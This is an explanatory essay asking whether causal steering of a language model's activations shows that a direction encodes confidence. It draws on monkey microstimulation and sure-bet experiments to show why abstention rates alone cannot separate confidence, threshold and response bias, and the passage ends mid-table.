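# What causal intervention evidence shows that an activation direction encodes confidence

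## What it would mean for a direction to encode confidence

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, then computes a long series of further lists, called activations, to produce its output. Researchers who study these activations often look for an *activation direction*, a vector in the space of activations along which some property, such as politeness or sentiment, appears to vary. Confidence may be one such property. If a model had an internal estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, and researchers could find the direction that encoded it, they could read the model's uncertainty without relying on what the model writes about itself.

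Evidence that a direction encodes confidence usually comes from intervention. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. They added a "high-confidence" vector to the model's activations on some runs and subtracted it on others. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest subtraction and on 7.0% under the strongest addition.

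The result fits three explanations equally well. The vector may have made the model more confident in its answers, lowered the confidence the model needed before answering, or made the fifth option less likely to be chosen without changing the model's confidence.

### Adding a vector to a running model

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ does this:

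h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the stream, Attn is the attention module, which brings in information from other positions, MLP is a small network that processes each position separately, and h′ is the stream after the attention module's output has been added. No layer overwrites the stream, so a vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer stays in the sum for all later layers unless one of them cancels it, and each layer may use it differently.

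*Activation steering* exploits this. The experimenter picks a vector v and a strength α, and replaces h with h + αv while the model runs. The most common recipe for v is a difference of means:

v = (mean of h on high-confidence trials) − (mean of h on low-confidence trials)

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups share, such as the question format, and keeps whatever differs between them on average. That includes confidence, because the experimenter sorted the trials by it, and anything else that tends to correlate with confidence.

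Kumaran and colleagues built their confidence vector only from trials that the model had answered correctly, so that the high- and low-confidence groups would not differ in accuracy. They ranked those trials by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. Confidence here means the probability the model gave to each option, rescaled to match how often the model is right. They chose 25 of the 75 trials at each end of the ranking, balancing which option number the model had picked. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of the prompt within each group, subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one, and scaled the result to 3% of the stream's usual length, with a multiplier between 0.5 and 2. The low-confidence vector was the same vector with its sign reversed.

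In the high group, the model's average confidence was 0.64 in its chosen answer and 0.12 in abstaining. In the low group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups therefore differ both in how confident the model was in its answer and in how close it was to choosing the fifth option, abstaining. A vector that averages over the groups could encode either difference or both.

There is some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) held the steering procedure fixed in three models and varied only the activations used to build the vector. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt, just before the model produced the behaviour, worked 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over text that already displayed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends on states that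 represent what the model is about to do. They tested behaviours such as emoji-heavy answers and refusals, but not confidence, so the finding does not show that a confidence vector does not encode confidence. It may still be relevant to the confidence vector of Kumaran and colleagues, which they also read from the last token of the prompt.

### What the reversal adds

That abstention falls when the vector goes in and rises when it comes out looks like strong evidence. It is weaker than it looks. Write g for the gradient of the log-odds of abstaining, meaning the list of how strongly each coordinate of the stream affects those odds. For small α,

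log-odds(h + αv) ≈ log-odds(h) + α(g · v)

Replacing v with −v changes the sign of the last term, so any vector with nonzero g · v will move abstention one way when added and the other way when subtracted, whatever it encodes. A two-way shift counts against the explanation that the vector merely damages the model, since damage would tend to push abstention the same way under both signs. Beyond that, it adds little to the evidence from a shift under one sign.

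The same approximation casts doubt on the idea of a single confidence direction. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out that many directions have no first-order effect on the output, so adding any of them to a working steering vector gives a different vector with the same behavioural effect. They added random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, and trait scores changed by an average of only 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations in the two models tested. However, two vectors would also look equivalent in this kind of test if both did very little. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude, from vectors that make a model refuse requests, that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only way the model represents refusal, and that successful steering is evidence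 of causal influence but does not explain the mechanism.

### The same question with an electrode

Neuroscientists faced this problem long before language models. In *microstimulation*, an experimenter inserts a fine electrode into the brain and passes a small current through it. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of such work in the visual cortex, explains that the current reversibly makes neurons near the tip fire, and that the size of the affected patch depends on the electrode and the strength of the current. Because the current excites nearby neurons, there is no exact counterpart of −v. To push an animal's choices the other way, the experimenter stimulates a different site, where the neurons respond most to the opposite stimulus.

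Cicmil and Krug also explain why researchers stimulate neurons as well as record from them. Recording shows which neurons carry information, but some may carry information that later stages of processing never use. For instance, certain cells in the visual cortex respond consistently to mismatched images in the two eyes, even though these images produce no coherent impression of depth.

When experimenters electrically stimulate a human patient's brain, they can ask what the patient experienced. One patient with an electrode over a colour-sensitive region reported a "blue, purple colour" during stimulation, and the same electrode later recorded its largest response to blue-purple. A monkey can't give such a report, so experimenters have to infer the effect of stimulation from which target the animal picks. Someone who has only a model's abstention rate is in roughly the same position.

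### Confidence, threshold and bias

*Confidence* here means an internal estimate of the probability that a chosen answer is correct. Kumaran and colleagues use the word this way, and the definition matches the leading theory of human confidence. However, *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* notes that behavioural studies are mixed on whether people's reports follow that theory. A report of confidence can differ from the internal estimate.

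The *threshold* is the level of confidence below which an animal or a model opts out. A *response bias* is a tendency towards one response that does not come from a change in the evidence or confidence, such as a habit of pressing the left-hand button.

The *AUROC* of a confidence signal is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case, usually a correct answer, above a randomly chosen negative case, usually a wrong one. Suppose a model has confidence 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on three questions it gets right, and 0.8 and 0.3 on two it gets wrong. The right answer has the higher confidence in four of the six right–wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average. Adding 0.1 to all five numbers would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, points out that two models with the same AUROC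 can place their thresholds quite differently.

*Selectivity* is the accuracy of the answers a model gives minus the accuracy of the answers it withholds. A model that abstained at random would have a selectivity of zero. In the same study by Kumaran and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it withheld answers to 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Assuming the option to abstain didn't change which questions it would have got right, its accuracy on the withheld ones would have been about 60%, and its selectivity roughly ten percentage points.

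### Three demands on "encodes"

Saying that a direction "encodes" confidence means more than saying that it has an effect. Philosophers of cognitive science have long argued over what makes an internal state a representation of something, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their widely shared criteria into tests for neural networks. The tests are whether a pattern of activations carries information about a property, whether the system uses that information to perform its task, and whether the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

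**Information.** To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the property from the activations. In Harding's terms the quantity of interest is the mutual information between property Z and activation h,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

which is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. A probe's average error (its cross-entropy loss) can never fall below H(Z | h), so a probe with a low error guarantees that the information is there. For confidence, Z would be whether the model's answer is correct.

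A probe's accuracy doesn't show how the model uses the information. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that detect a concept very well but suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted.

**Use.** Harding's test for use is to remove the information from the activation, leave everything else in place, and see whether performance suffers. Removing only that information is hard. Harding's example is the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us." Suppose a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT stops favouring "waves" over "wave". BERT may have been using the information about number, but the same failure would occur if the edit had scrambled the information about which noun goes with the verb. As a control, Harding therefore requires that probes for every other property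 give nearly the same predictions after the edit as before it.

Steering differs from this test because adding the same vector on every trial removes nothing at the layer where it is added. The activations for easy and hard questions shift by the same amount, so the difference between them is unchanged. Steering is closer to another of Harding's interventions, which pushes the activation towards a chosen value of the property. The control condition applies there too, and for a confidence vector it would mean that the model's threshold and its bias towards one response did not change.

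The error condition requires that a representation can be wrong. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), which adopts the same three conditions, suggests testing this by shifting the activation so that the probe's prediction comes closer to the truth, then checking whether the model performs better. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this condition as a criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a particular task. It also objects to tying representation to one task at a time.

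An account of how a direction encodes confidence should allow that confidence to be wrong, whatever the general theory of representation turns out to be, because overconfidence is confidence that is in error. This error shows only over many questions, when answers held at 90% confidence are right much less than 90% of the time. A single wrong answer at 90% confidence is not necessarily a misjudgment, since one in ten such answers should be wrong. A steering vector that raised confidence without adding knowledge would produce overconfidence that shows up across many questions in this way.

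### Why abstention cannot separate the explanations

Most of the argument can be put in one formula. Let C be the model's confidence in its best answer and T its threshold. Behaviour is noisy, so abstention should grow more likely as C drops below T without jumping from never to always:

P(abstain) = sigmoid((T − C)/τ), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

τ sets how gradually the probability of abstaining, P, falls as C rises past the threshold T. When τ is close to zero, P drops from one to zero almost immediately at T, and when τ is large, it falls slowly over a wide range of C. P is one half when C equals T. The log-odds of abstaining, ln(P/(1 − P)), are easier to work with because under this rule they equal (T − C)/τ.

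Kumaran and colleagues fitted values of about T = 0.77 and τ = 0.20 to GPT-4o. With these values, if C = 0.60 on a question, the log-odds of abstaining are (0.77 − 0.60)/0.20 = 0.85, so the model abstains with probability 0.70. Suppose steering does one of the following.

- It raises confidence by 0.20. The log-odds become (0.77 − 0.80)/0.20 = −0.15.
- It lowers the threshold by 0.20. The log-odds become (0.57 − 0.60)/0.20 = −0.15.
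- It leaves confidence and threshold alone and pushes on the response, subtracting 1 from the log-odds. They become 0.85 − 1 = −0.15.

The probability of abstaining is 0.46 each time.

An obvious next step is to vary the threshold. An experimenter can instruct a model to answer only when it is more than 50% sure, or 90%, and trace out a whole curve in place of a single point. It doesn't help. Raising C by an amount d gives log-odds of (T − C − d)/τ. Lowering whatever threshold the model has adopted by d gives (T − d − C)/τ, and subtracting d/τ from the log-odds gives (T − C)/τ − d/τ. These are the same expression for every T and every C. For the question with C = 0.60:

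| Threshold before steering | P(abstain), no steering | Confidence + 0.20 | Threshold − 0.20 | Log-odds − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Making the questions easier or harder doesn't distinguish the three explanations either, since it only changes C. Selectivity doesn't distinguish them if steering leaves the answers themselves unchanged. Each question then has the same chance of being answered under all three explanations, so the expected share of correct answers among those given is also the same.

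Fitting the curve statistically has the same problem. A regression of abstention on confidence estimates a slope, −1/τ, and an intercept. If the model has a threshold T and a constant response bias b against abstaining, the intercept is T/τ − b, and the regression cannot separate T from b. The threshold that researchers report is the intercept multiplied by τ, so it includes any response bias.

The match assumes a shift of the same size on every question. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so a vector that raised it could do so only slightly on questions where the model was already nearly certain. An experiment could look for the resulting bend in the curve. But a change in threshold or a push on the response might also have effects that differ from question to question. A push of the right size can produce any abstention probability that a change in confidence can produce on a given question, and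 so can a new threshold, if it may lie below 0 or above 1. A change in confidence cannot produce every probability that the other two can. With T = 0.77 and τ = 0.20, even complete certainty (C = 1) leaves an abstention probability of about 0.24, so a lower probability would require something besides extra confidence. Within the range that changes in confidence can produce, we can distinguish the three only by assuming how each may vary.

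Changing τ would help a little more, because it would distinguish a shift in confidence from a fixed push on the log-odds. If τ is halved, a shift of 0.20 in confidence moves the log-odds by 2, while a fixed push still moves them by 1. But a change in the threshold would still look exactly like a change in confidence, and no obvious instruction makes a model's rule softer or sharper without changing anything else.

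The explanations can also be true together, because one intervention can change two quantities. Cacioli's study varied sampling temperature, which controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word. The hypothesis was that this would shift the criterion, the signal-detection counterpart of the threshold, without changing the AUROC. Across 168,000 trials with three small models, the criterion did shift, but the AUROC also rose by between 0.07 and 0.15, even as accuracy fell. There is no more reason to expect a steering vector built from averages over many differences to change only one quantity.

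Research on perception has long dealt with the same ambiguity. In *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, Dong, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent that saw motion in a distorted way and earned rewards for reporting it correctly. After about 20 sessions, its responses no longer showed the distortion because it had learned to shift its decision criterion just enough to compensate, although it still saw the motion wrongly. Dong and colleagues write that an ordinary two-choice task can't show whether a response bias is perceptual or decisional without other tasks or conditions.

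Witthoft, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, measured response times as well as choices. Their six volunteers looked at a happy or a sad face and then judged faces in between. After a happy face, people called more of the in-between faces sad, which could mean that those faces looked sadder or that people needed less evidence to call them sad. On the researchers' model, a pure change in the sensory evidence should shift the curve of response times along with the curve of choices, whereas needing less evidence for one answer should make that answer faster. The response times suggested that both changes had occurred. Testing the claim that a steering vector raises a model's confidence likewise requires further measurements, for which the three explanations predict different results.

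## Stimulating motion-sensitive neurons changes what monkeys choose

Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have been able to change a monkey's judgment of which way a pattern of dots is moving by stimulating neurons in its visual cortex. They also had to show that the stimulation changed the evidence behind the judgment and did not simply push the animal towards one response.

### The random-dot task and area MT

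In the random-dot task, a monkey keeps its gaze on a central point while dots flicker in a circular patch elsewhere on the screen. Some dots move together in one direction, and the rest reappear at random positions. The percentage that move together is the *coherence*. At 100% all the dots move one way, and at 0% there is no net motion. After a second or two the patch disappears, two targets light up on opposite sides of the screen, and the monkey reports the direction by moving its eyes to one of them. It gets a drink if it is correct. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes a session in which a monkey answered 82% of trials correctly at a coherence of only 6.1%.

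More than 90% of neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex, are direction-selective, meaning that each fires most for motion in its preferred direction. Neurons with the same preferred direction sit together in columns, and the preference changes in an orderly way from one column to the next. The experiment depends on this arrangement because an electrode excites the neurons near its tip. If those neurons preferred unrelated directions, stimulating them would not signal any particular direction.

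Earlier evidence had already suggested that monkeys use these neurons for the task. When the researchers destroyed part of MT with a toxin, the monkey needed three to eight times as much coherence as before in the affected half of its visual field. Its performance in the other half and its ability to judge the orientation of stationary stripes did not change. Single MT neurons also carried enough information to support performance similar to the monkey's. For each of 60 neurons, Newsome and colleagues calculated the threshold of an observer who relied only on that neuron's firing and that of a hypothetical neuron with the opposite preference. For 76% of the neurons, this threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's own.

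### The size of the shift

Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) looked for sites in MT where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres of electrode travel. They placed the dots in the part of the visual field that the neurons responded to, and moved them in either the preferred direction or the opposite (null) direction. On a random half of the trials, they applied 10-microampere pulses through the electrode, 200 times a second, for as long as the dots were visible. An earlier study had estimated that such a current directly excites neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip.

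The experiment covered 62 sites in three monkeys. Stimulation changed the monkeys' choices significantly at 30 sites, and at 29 of those the monkey chose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often.

To measure the size of the effect, researchers fit a curve of this form:

log-odds(preferred choice) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂I

C is the coherence, which is positive for motion in the preferred direction and negative for motion in the null direction. I is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on the others. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the amount of coherent motion that would have changed the choices as much as the current did. Newsome and colleagues estimated this amount at 7.7% and 20.1% for two of the sites.

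Dividing β₂ by β₁ only converts it to units of coherence. β₂ is a constant shift in the log-odds, like the ones that were impossible to tell apart in the case of abstention, and any such shift can be converted to coherence, whatever causes it. So those figures don't show that the monkey saw that much extra motion.

### Could the current have pushed the response?

The monkey answers by looking at a target, so the current may have made it favour the target for the neurons' preferred direction without changing what it saw. Or the monkey may have felt the current as an odd sensation and learned a particular response to it.

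A general effect on eye movements cannot explain the results, because preferred directions and target positions varied widely from site to site. On one path through MT, Newsome and colleagues found two sites only 250 micrometres apart where the current biased choices in opposite directions. Stimulating each column could still have simply biased eye movements towards a particular target, but that bias should not depend on where the dots were. The current had a consistent effect only when the dots overlapped the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons responded to. When the dots were elsewhere, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared.

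The effect also depends on the question the monkey has to answer. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment by Uka and DeAngelis in which stimulating MT biased monkeys' judgements of large differences in depth but not of fine ones. In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, monkeys judged which way a transparent cylinder of dots was rotating. The dots on its near and far surfaces move in opposite directions, so a signal for rightward motion alone should favour neither rotation. Stimulating neurons that preferred rightward motion at the near depth biased choices towards one rotation, and stimulating those that preferred it at the far depth biased choices towards the other. The current therefore biased choices according to what the neurons represented about the cylinder. One could still describe this as a bias on the response, but that bias would have to match the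 neurons' tuning for both motion and depth.

The monkeys had no incentive to follow the current. They earned a drink only for reporting the dots correctly, so they missed one whenever the current made them answer wrongly. In 1992 Salzman and colleagues found that monkeys developed a bias against the current's effect. They favoured the null direction on trials without current, which they had not done before the experimenters introduced stimulation. Cicmil and Krug explain that the monkeys seem to have been evening out their answers, choosing the preferred direction less often on all trials because the current made them choose it too often. The simulated agent of Dong and colleagues shifted its criterion for a similar reason. A monkey that could tell when the current was on would have done better to correct its answers only then, so the bias on unstimulated trials suggests that the monkeys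 could not tell.

Other experiments gave monkeys more than two possible answers. Salzman and Newsome (1994) found that when the dots and the stimulated neurons signalled very different directions, the stronger signal tended to determine the choice. Directly biasing the response might also produce this result. Nichols and Newsome (2002) let monkeys report any direction. When the two signalled directions were less than about 135° apart, the monkeys' reports tended to fall between them, as if the brain had averaged the two signals. A bias towards one fixed target would less easily produce an in-between answer, although the brain might conceivably average two planned eye movements as well.

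### Reaction times

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let two monkeys answer as soon as they were ready. A current of 5 microamperes biased choices towards the preferred direction at 15 of 20 sites. At those sites, it shortened reaction times for correct choices in the preferred direction by just under 40 milliseconds. It lengthened them for correct choices in the null direction, by 44 milliseconds in one monkey and 58 in the other.

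Null choices, in which the monkey chose against the current, were slower with the current on. If the current had determined the response on some trials and done nothing on the rest, these choices should have taken no longer than usual. Ditterich and colleagues also expressed both effects as equivalent changes in coherence. The shift in choices was equivalent to 13.7% coherence in one monkey and 27.7% in the other, while the shift in reaction times was equivalent to 11.6% and 17.4%. The two estimates correlated at 0.97 across sites, although the estimate from reaction times was smaller on average. With the current on, the monkeys were slowest when the dots moved in the null direction just strongly enough to cancel the current's effect.

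But a response bias could also speed up one answer and slow down the other. In the standard model of these decisions, the brain adds up noisy evidence until the running total, called the *decision variable*, reaches one of two bounds, one for each answer. The sign of the total gives the choice, and its size is related to confidence. Extra motion adds a little to the total at every moment. A response bias can instead start the total closer to one bound, which makes that answer more likely and faster, and the other slower.

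Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, found something close to a head start when they stimulated the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). Neurons there fire before eye movements to a particular place, and their firing rises or falls as evidence accumulates for or against that movement. They stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys, with one of the two targets, but never the dots, in the area to which the neurons responded. As in MT, the current made one choice more frequent and faster and the other slower. But the effect on choices was equivalent to only 2.1% coherence in one monkey and 1.0% in the other, and the effect on reaction times was larger. When they compared LIP and MT sites with similar effects on reaction time, the effect on choices averaged 1.6% coherence for LIP and 11.1% for MT.

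The model explains the difference. Suppose that the bounds are at +A and −A, that the evidence at each step has variance 1, and that its average is kC, where C is the coherence in per cent. If the total starts at zero, the log-odds of reaching the upper bound first are 2AkC. For one monkey, Hanks and colleagues fitted A = 13.4 and k = 0.0056, so each percentage point of coherence adds 0.15 to the log-odds. Now give the total a head start of 17% of the distance to the upper bound. With no net motion in the dots, the probability of the favoured choice rises from 0.50 to (1 + 0.17)/2, or about 0.58. Extra motion of 2.3% coherence would do the same. The effects on decision time are quite different:

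| Change, with no net motion in the dots | P(favoured choice) | Time to decide, favoured choice | Time to decide, other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start of 17% | 0.58 | 12% shorter | 10% longer |
| Extra motion of 2.3% | 0.58 | 1% shorter | 1% shorter |

Hanks and colleagues fitted the model to data from both areas in this monkey, letting the current add to the evidence, give the running total a head start, or do both. In the best fit, stimulating MT was equivalent to adding motion of 9.3% coherence, with no reliable head start. Stimulating LIP gave a head start of 16.9% and did not reliably add to the evidence.

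This is probably the best answer to the response-bias objection, because it compares the MT current with an intervention nearer the response. An experimenter who saw only the shift in choices could have described both currents as added motion. The effect of the LIP current was not purely motor. When the monkeys looked at a single target without having to make a decision, the current changed their reaction times by about a millisecond, which was not statistically significant.

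### Larger rewards weaken the current's effect

In *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* (2015), Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues stimulated MT in two monkeys during the rotating-cylinder task and roughly doubled the reward for a correct answer after a run of correct answers. When the reward was large, the monkeys judged the cylinder more accurately and the current had less effect on their choices.

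Part of that would be expected if the current gave the response a fixed push, because a monkey that is more sensitive to the picture needs a smaller change in it to match the same push. Cicmil and colleagues therefore divided the shift at each site by the monkey's discrimination threshold, which removes this effect. Across the 28 sites where the current had worked, the median still fell from 0.88 to 0.67. In their model, large rewards changed the distance to the bounds and also made the monkeys' visual neurons more sensitive to the cylinder, so the current had relatively less influence.

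Alternatively, the monkeys might have noticed the current and corrected for it more carefully when the reward was larger. To test this, Cicmil and colleagues replaced the current with an extra depth signal in the picture on half the trials, much as Salzman and colleagues had added motion to the dots in 1992. They marked these trials clearly by turning the dots from black to white, and rewarded only answers that would have been correct without the added signal. After 45,000 training trials, the monkey's choices still followed the added signal, and the size of the reward did not significantly change the signal's effect. If a monkey did not correct more for a clearly marked signal when the reward was large, it seems unlikely to have done so for a current it probably could not detect. The control involved only one monkey, though, and an added depth signal may not feel like a current.

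### Stimulating an area and silencing it

Stimulation shows that activity in an area can influence a choice, but not that the animal normally depends on that area. For MT there is also evidence of dependence, since damage to it impairs judgements of motion.

The evidence for LIP is more mixed. The activity of its neurons predicts a monkey's choices, but Katz and colleagues (2016) found that inactivating LIP had little effect on choices in a motion task. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* notes that, given this evidence, LIP may play no causal part in judging motion, and its activity may reflect feedback from regions that do. A later study of four monkeys, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, reports that inactivation does impair decisions but that the animals compensate. According to *A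 neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, inactivating LIP on one side of the brain biased choices towards that side in some studies and had no effect in another.

If the brain can compensate for a silenced area, finding no effect from silencing it is weak evidence that the area normally plays no part in a monkey's choices. Changing those choices by stimulating the area is also weak evidence that it normally does play a part. Similarly, steering a model along a direction may change its answers even if that direction contributes little to them without steering.

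### Higher visual cortex

Researchers have extended the method to the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to complex objects. Cicmil and Krug review an experiment by Afraz and colleagues in which stimulating face-selective sites made monkeys more likely to classify an image as a face. The size of the effect depended on how selective the site was for faces.

In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used an artificial neural network laid out like a sheet of cortex to choose which sites to stimulate and which images to show. Their results are less conclusive. In a first experiment, with two monkeys, the network's predictions correlated with the measured shifts in choice (r = 0.58 and 0.53), but the shifts were not significantly greater than zero overall. In a second experiment, with one monkey, choices shifted in the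 intended direction (p = 0.043), but the correlation with the predictions was only 0.09. They did not test randomly chosen sites and images for comparison, so it is unclear how much the network's guidance contributed to the shift.

### What choices leave open about confidence

The MT experiments strongly suggest that the current affects choices and reaction times the way evidence about motion would. None of them measured confidence. The monkey had to choose a direction on every trial and could not show that it was unsure. Reaction time is the closest they came to a measure of confidence, since monkeys were slowest when the dots and the current together gave the least reason to choose either direction, but an animal can also be slow because it is being careful.

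If the current adds evidence and confidence depends on that evidence, stimulation should raise confidence when it agrees with the dots and lower confidence when it weakly opposes them. But the current might also add noise, and Ditterich and colleagues found slightly shallower choice curves under stimulation, which suggests it added some. Or the artificial activity might seem strange to the monkey and make it less sure of every answer, even as its choices shifted in the usual way. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to let the monkey skip the choice and take a small guaranteed reward, or *sure bet*, instead.

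## Stimulating the same neurons while monkeys bet on their choices

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, offered two monkeys a sure bet in the random-dot task. The dots moved for 100 to 900 milliseconds and disappeared, and the monkey then waited 1.2 to 1.8 seconds before answering. On a random half of the trials, a third target for the sure bet appeared during the wait, at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Looking at it always earned a drink about 80% as large as the drink for choosing the correct direction. Choosing the wrong direction brought no drink and a short time-out.

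While the dots were moving, the monkey could not know whether the sure-bet target would appear, so it had reason to choose a direction on every trial. This makes it less likely that the sure bet was just a third answer competing with the two directions. When Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, abstaining was one of five options from the start.

### What declining the bet reveals

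The monkeys took the bet more often when the motion was weak or brief. They were also more accurate when they turned the bet down than when it wasn't offered. This improvement appeared at almost every motion strength and viewing time, and also on trials that replayed exactly the same dots. Monkeys could produce the first result without assessing their own evidence, by learning that faint motion often leads to errors. That wouldn't explain the improvement on the replays, because a monkey that judged only the difficulty of the picture would have treated all replays of the same dots alike, and turning down the bet would not have been linked to higher accuracy.

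To use invented numbers, suppose the dots give the monkey an amount of evidence x, which averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with a standard deviation of 1. The monkey answers according to the sign of x. Its chance of being correct is 1/(1 + e^(−2|x|)), which reaches 80% at |x| = 0.7. If we ignore the time-out, a monkey that wants to drink as much as possible should take the bet whenever |x| is below 0.7.

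Without the bet, this monkey is right on 84% of trials. With the bet, it opts out of 34% of trials and is right on 93% of the rest. It would have been right on 66% of the trials it opted out of, so its selectivity is 27 percentage points (93 minus 66). If it had opted out of a random 34% of equally difficult trials, its accuracy on the rest would have stayed at 84%.

The improvement alone doesn't exclude cruder strategies. A monkey would also be more accurate after declining the bet if it took the bet whenever its attention had wandered, or if it sometimes gave up on the dots, hoped for the third target and guessed when that target didn't appear. The size of the improvement is a better argument against these strategies. Kiani and Shadlen took a model that assumes neither strategy and fitted its three free parameters to how often the monkeys took the bet and how accurate they were when it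 wasn't offered. The model then predicted the monkeys' accuracy after they declined the bet (R² = 0.95), using no data from those trials in the fit.

### From accumulated evidence to confidence

The model extends the account of choices and reaction times in which the brain adds up noisy evidence. The sign of the running total v, the decision variable, still gives the direction. Confidence is the probability that this direction is correct, given v and the time t that has passed. With rightward and leftward motion equally common, the log-odds of rightward motion are

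log-odds(right | v, t) = ln [ Σᵢ p(v, t | right, Cᵢ) p(Cᵢ) / Σᵢ p(v, t | left, Cᵢ) p(Cᵢ) ]

The sums run over every motion strength Cᵢ in the experiment, because the monkey doesn't know which one it is watching. The monkey takes the sure bet if the log-odds that its chosen direction is correct are below a fixed threshold.

Time matters because of that uncertainty about motion strength. Suppose the evidence at each step has a variance of 1 and averages 0.5 for strong motion and 0.05 for weak motion, and that the two strengths are equally common. If the evidence adds up to 10 after 20 steps, the choice it favors has a 96% chance of being right. With the same total after 200 steps, the chance is only 73%, because strong motion would almost certainly have produced a much larger total by then.

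People also seem to use time in this way. Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, had six volunteers report the direction of moving dots and their confidence with a single eye movement. At any given motion strength, the volunteers were less confident when they took longer. In a second experiment with five volunteers, the researchers interrupted some weak-motion trials by playing the previous 160 milliseconds of dots in reverse, which roughly cancelled the evidence from those frames. Decisions took 223 milliseconds longer on average and accuracy did not detectably change, but confidence fell. An intervention that only slowed a decision might therefore also lower confidence.

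Kiani and Shadlen also looked for the decision variable in the brain by recording from 70 neurons in LIP, the parietal area whose activity follows the evidence for an eye movement. Each neuron fired more when the monkey was going to look at one direction target and less when it was going to look at the other. When the monkey later took the bet, the neurons fired at a rate between the two, even before the third target had appeared.

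Firing before sure bets varied significantly less from trial to trial than it would have if the in-between average came from mixing trials with high firing and trials with low firing. Even when the dots were identical, a monkey was less likely to take the sure bet if the neuron's firing was further from the middle. Firing in another 19 neurons, which responded to the place where the third target would appear, did not predict the choice until that target appeared, so the monkeys do not seem to have been weighing three options from the beginning.

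These recordings link the decision variable to confidence, but only an intervention can show that changing the evidence would change the bets.

### Current during the bet

In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2014), Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues combined the sure bet with microstimulation. They stimulated 63 sites in two monkeys, 32 in MT and 31 in the medial superior temporal area (MST), where neurons are also selective for the direction of motion. On a random half of 53,134 trials, they applied 5 to 10 microamperes while the dots were moving. As in the earlier experiments, the monkeys got no reward if they chose the direction favored by the stimulation when the dots moved the other way.

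On average, the monkeys took the sure bet slightly less often with the current on. If the artificial activity had made them less sure of every answer, they would have taken it more often. Across sessions, the rates with and without current rose and fell together (r = 0.88).

The effect is larger than the average suggests. The frequency of sure bets forms a bell-shaped curve when plotted against motion strength, from strong null motion on the left to strong preferred motion on the right. The monkeys took the sure bet most often when the motion was weakest and rarely when it was strong. The current shifted this curve towards null motion. It shifted the choice curve the same way, and the sizes of the two shifts were closely correlated across sessions (r = 0.87).

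The same current had opposite effects on confidence depending on which way the dots moved. Compared with trials without current, the monkeys took the sure bet less often when the dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction and more often when they moved in the opposite (null) direction. This is expected if the current adds evidence for the preferred direction.

### Why a lower threshold would look different

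We can compare the explanations using the invented monkey, with +1 now standing for preferred motion and −1 for null motion. The monkey applies the same rule when there is no net motion. The table gives its probability of taking the bet under four possible effects of the current.

| Effect of the current | Null motion | No net motion | Preferred motion | Direction choices when there is no bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
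| None | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.34 | Unchanged |
| Adds 0.5 to the evidence | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.20 | More often preferred |
| Lowers the threshold from 80% to 73% | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.24 | Unchanged |
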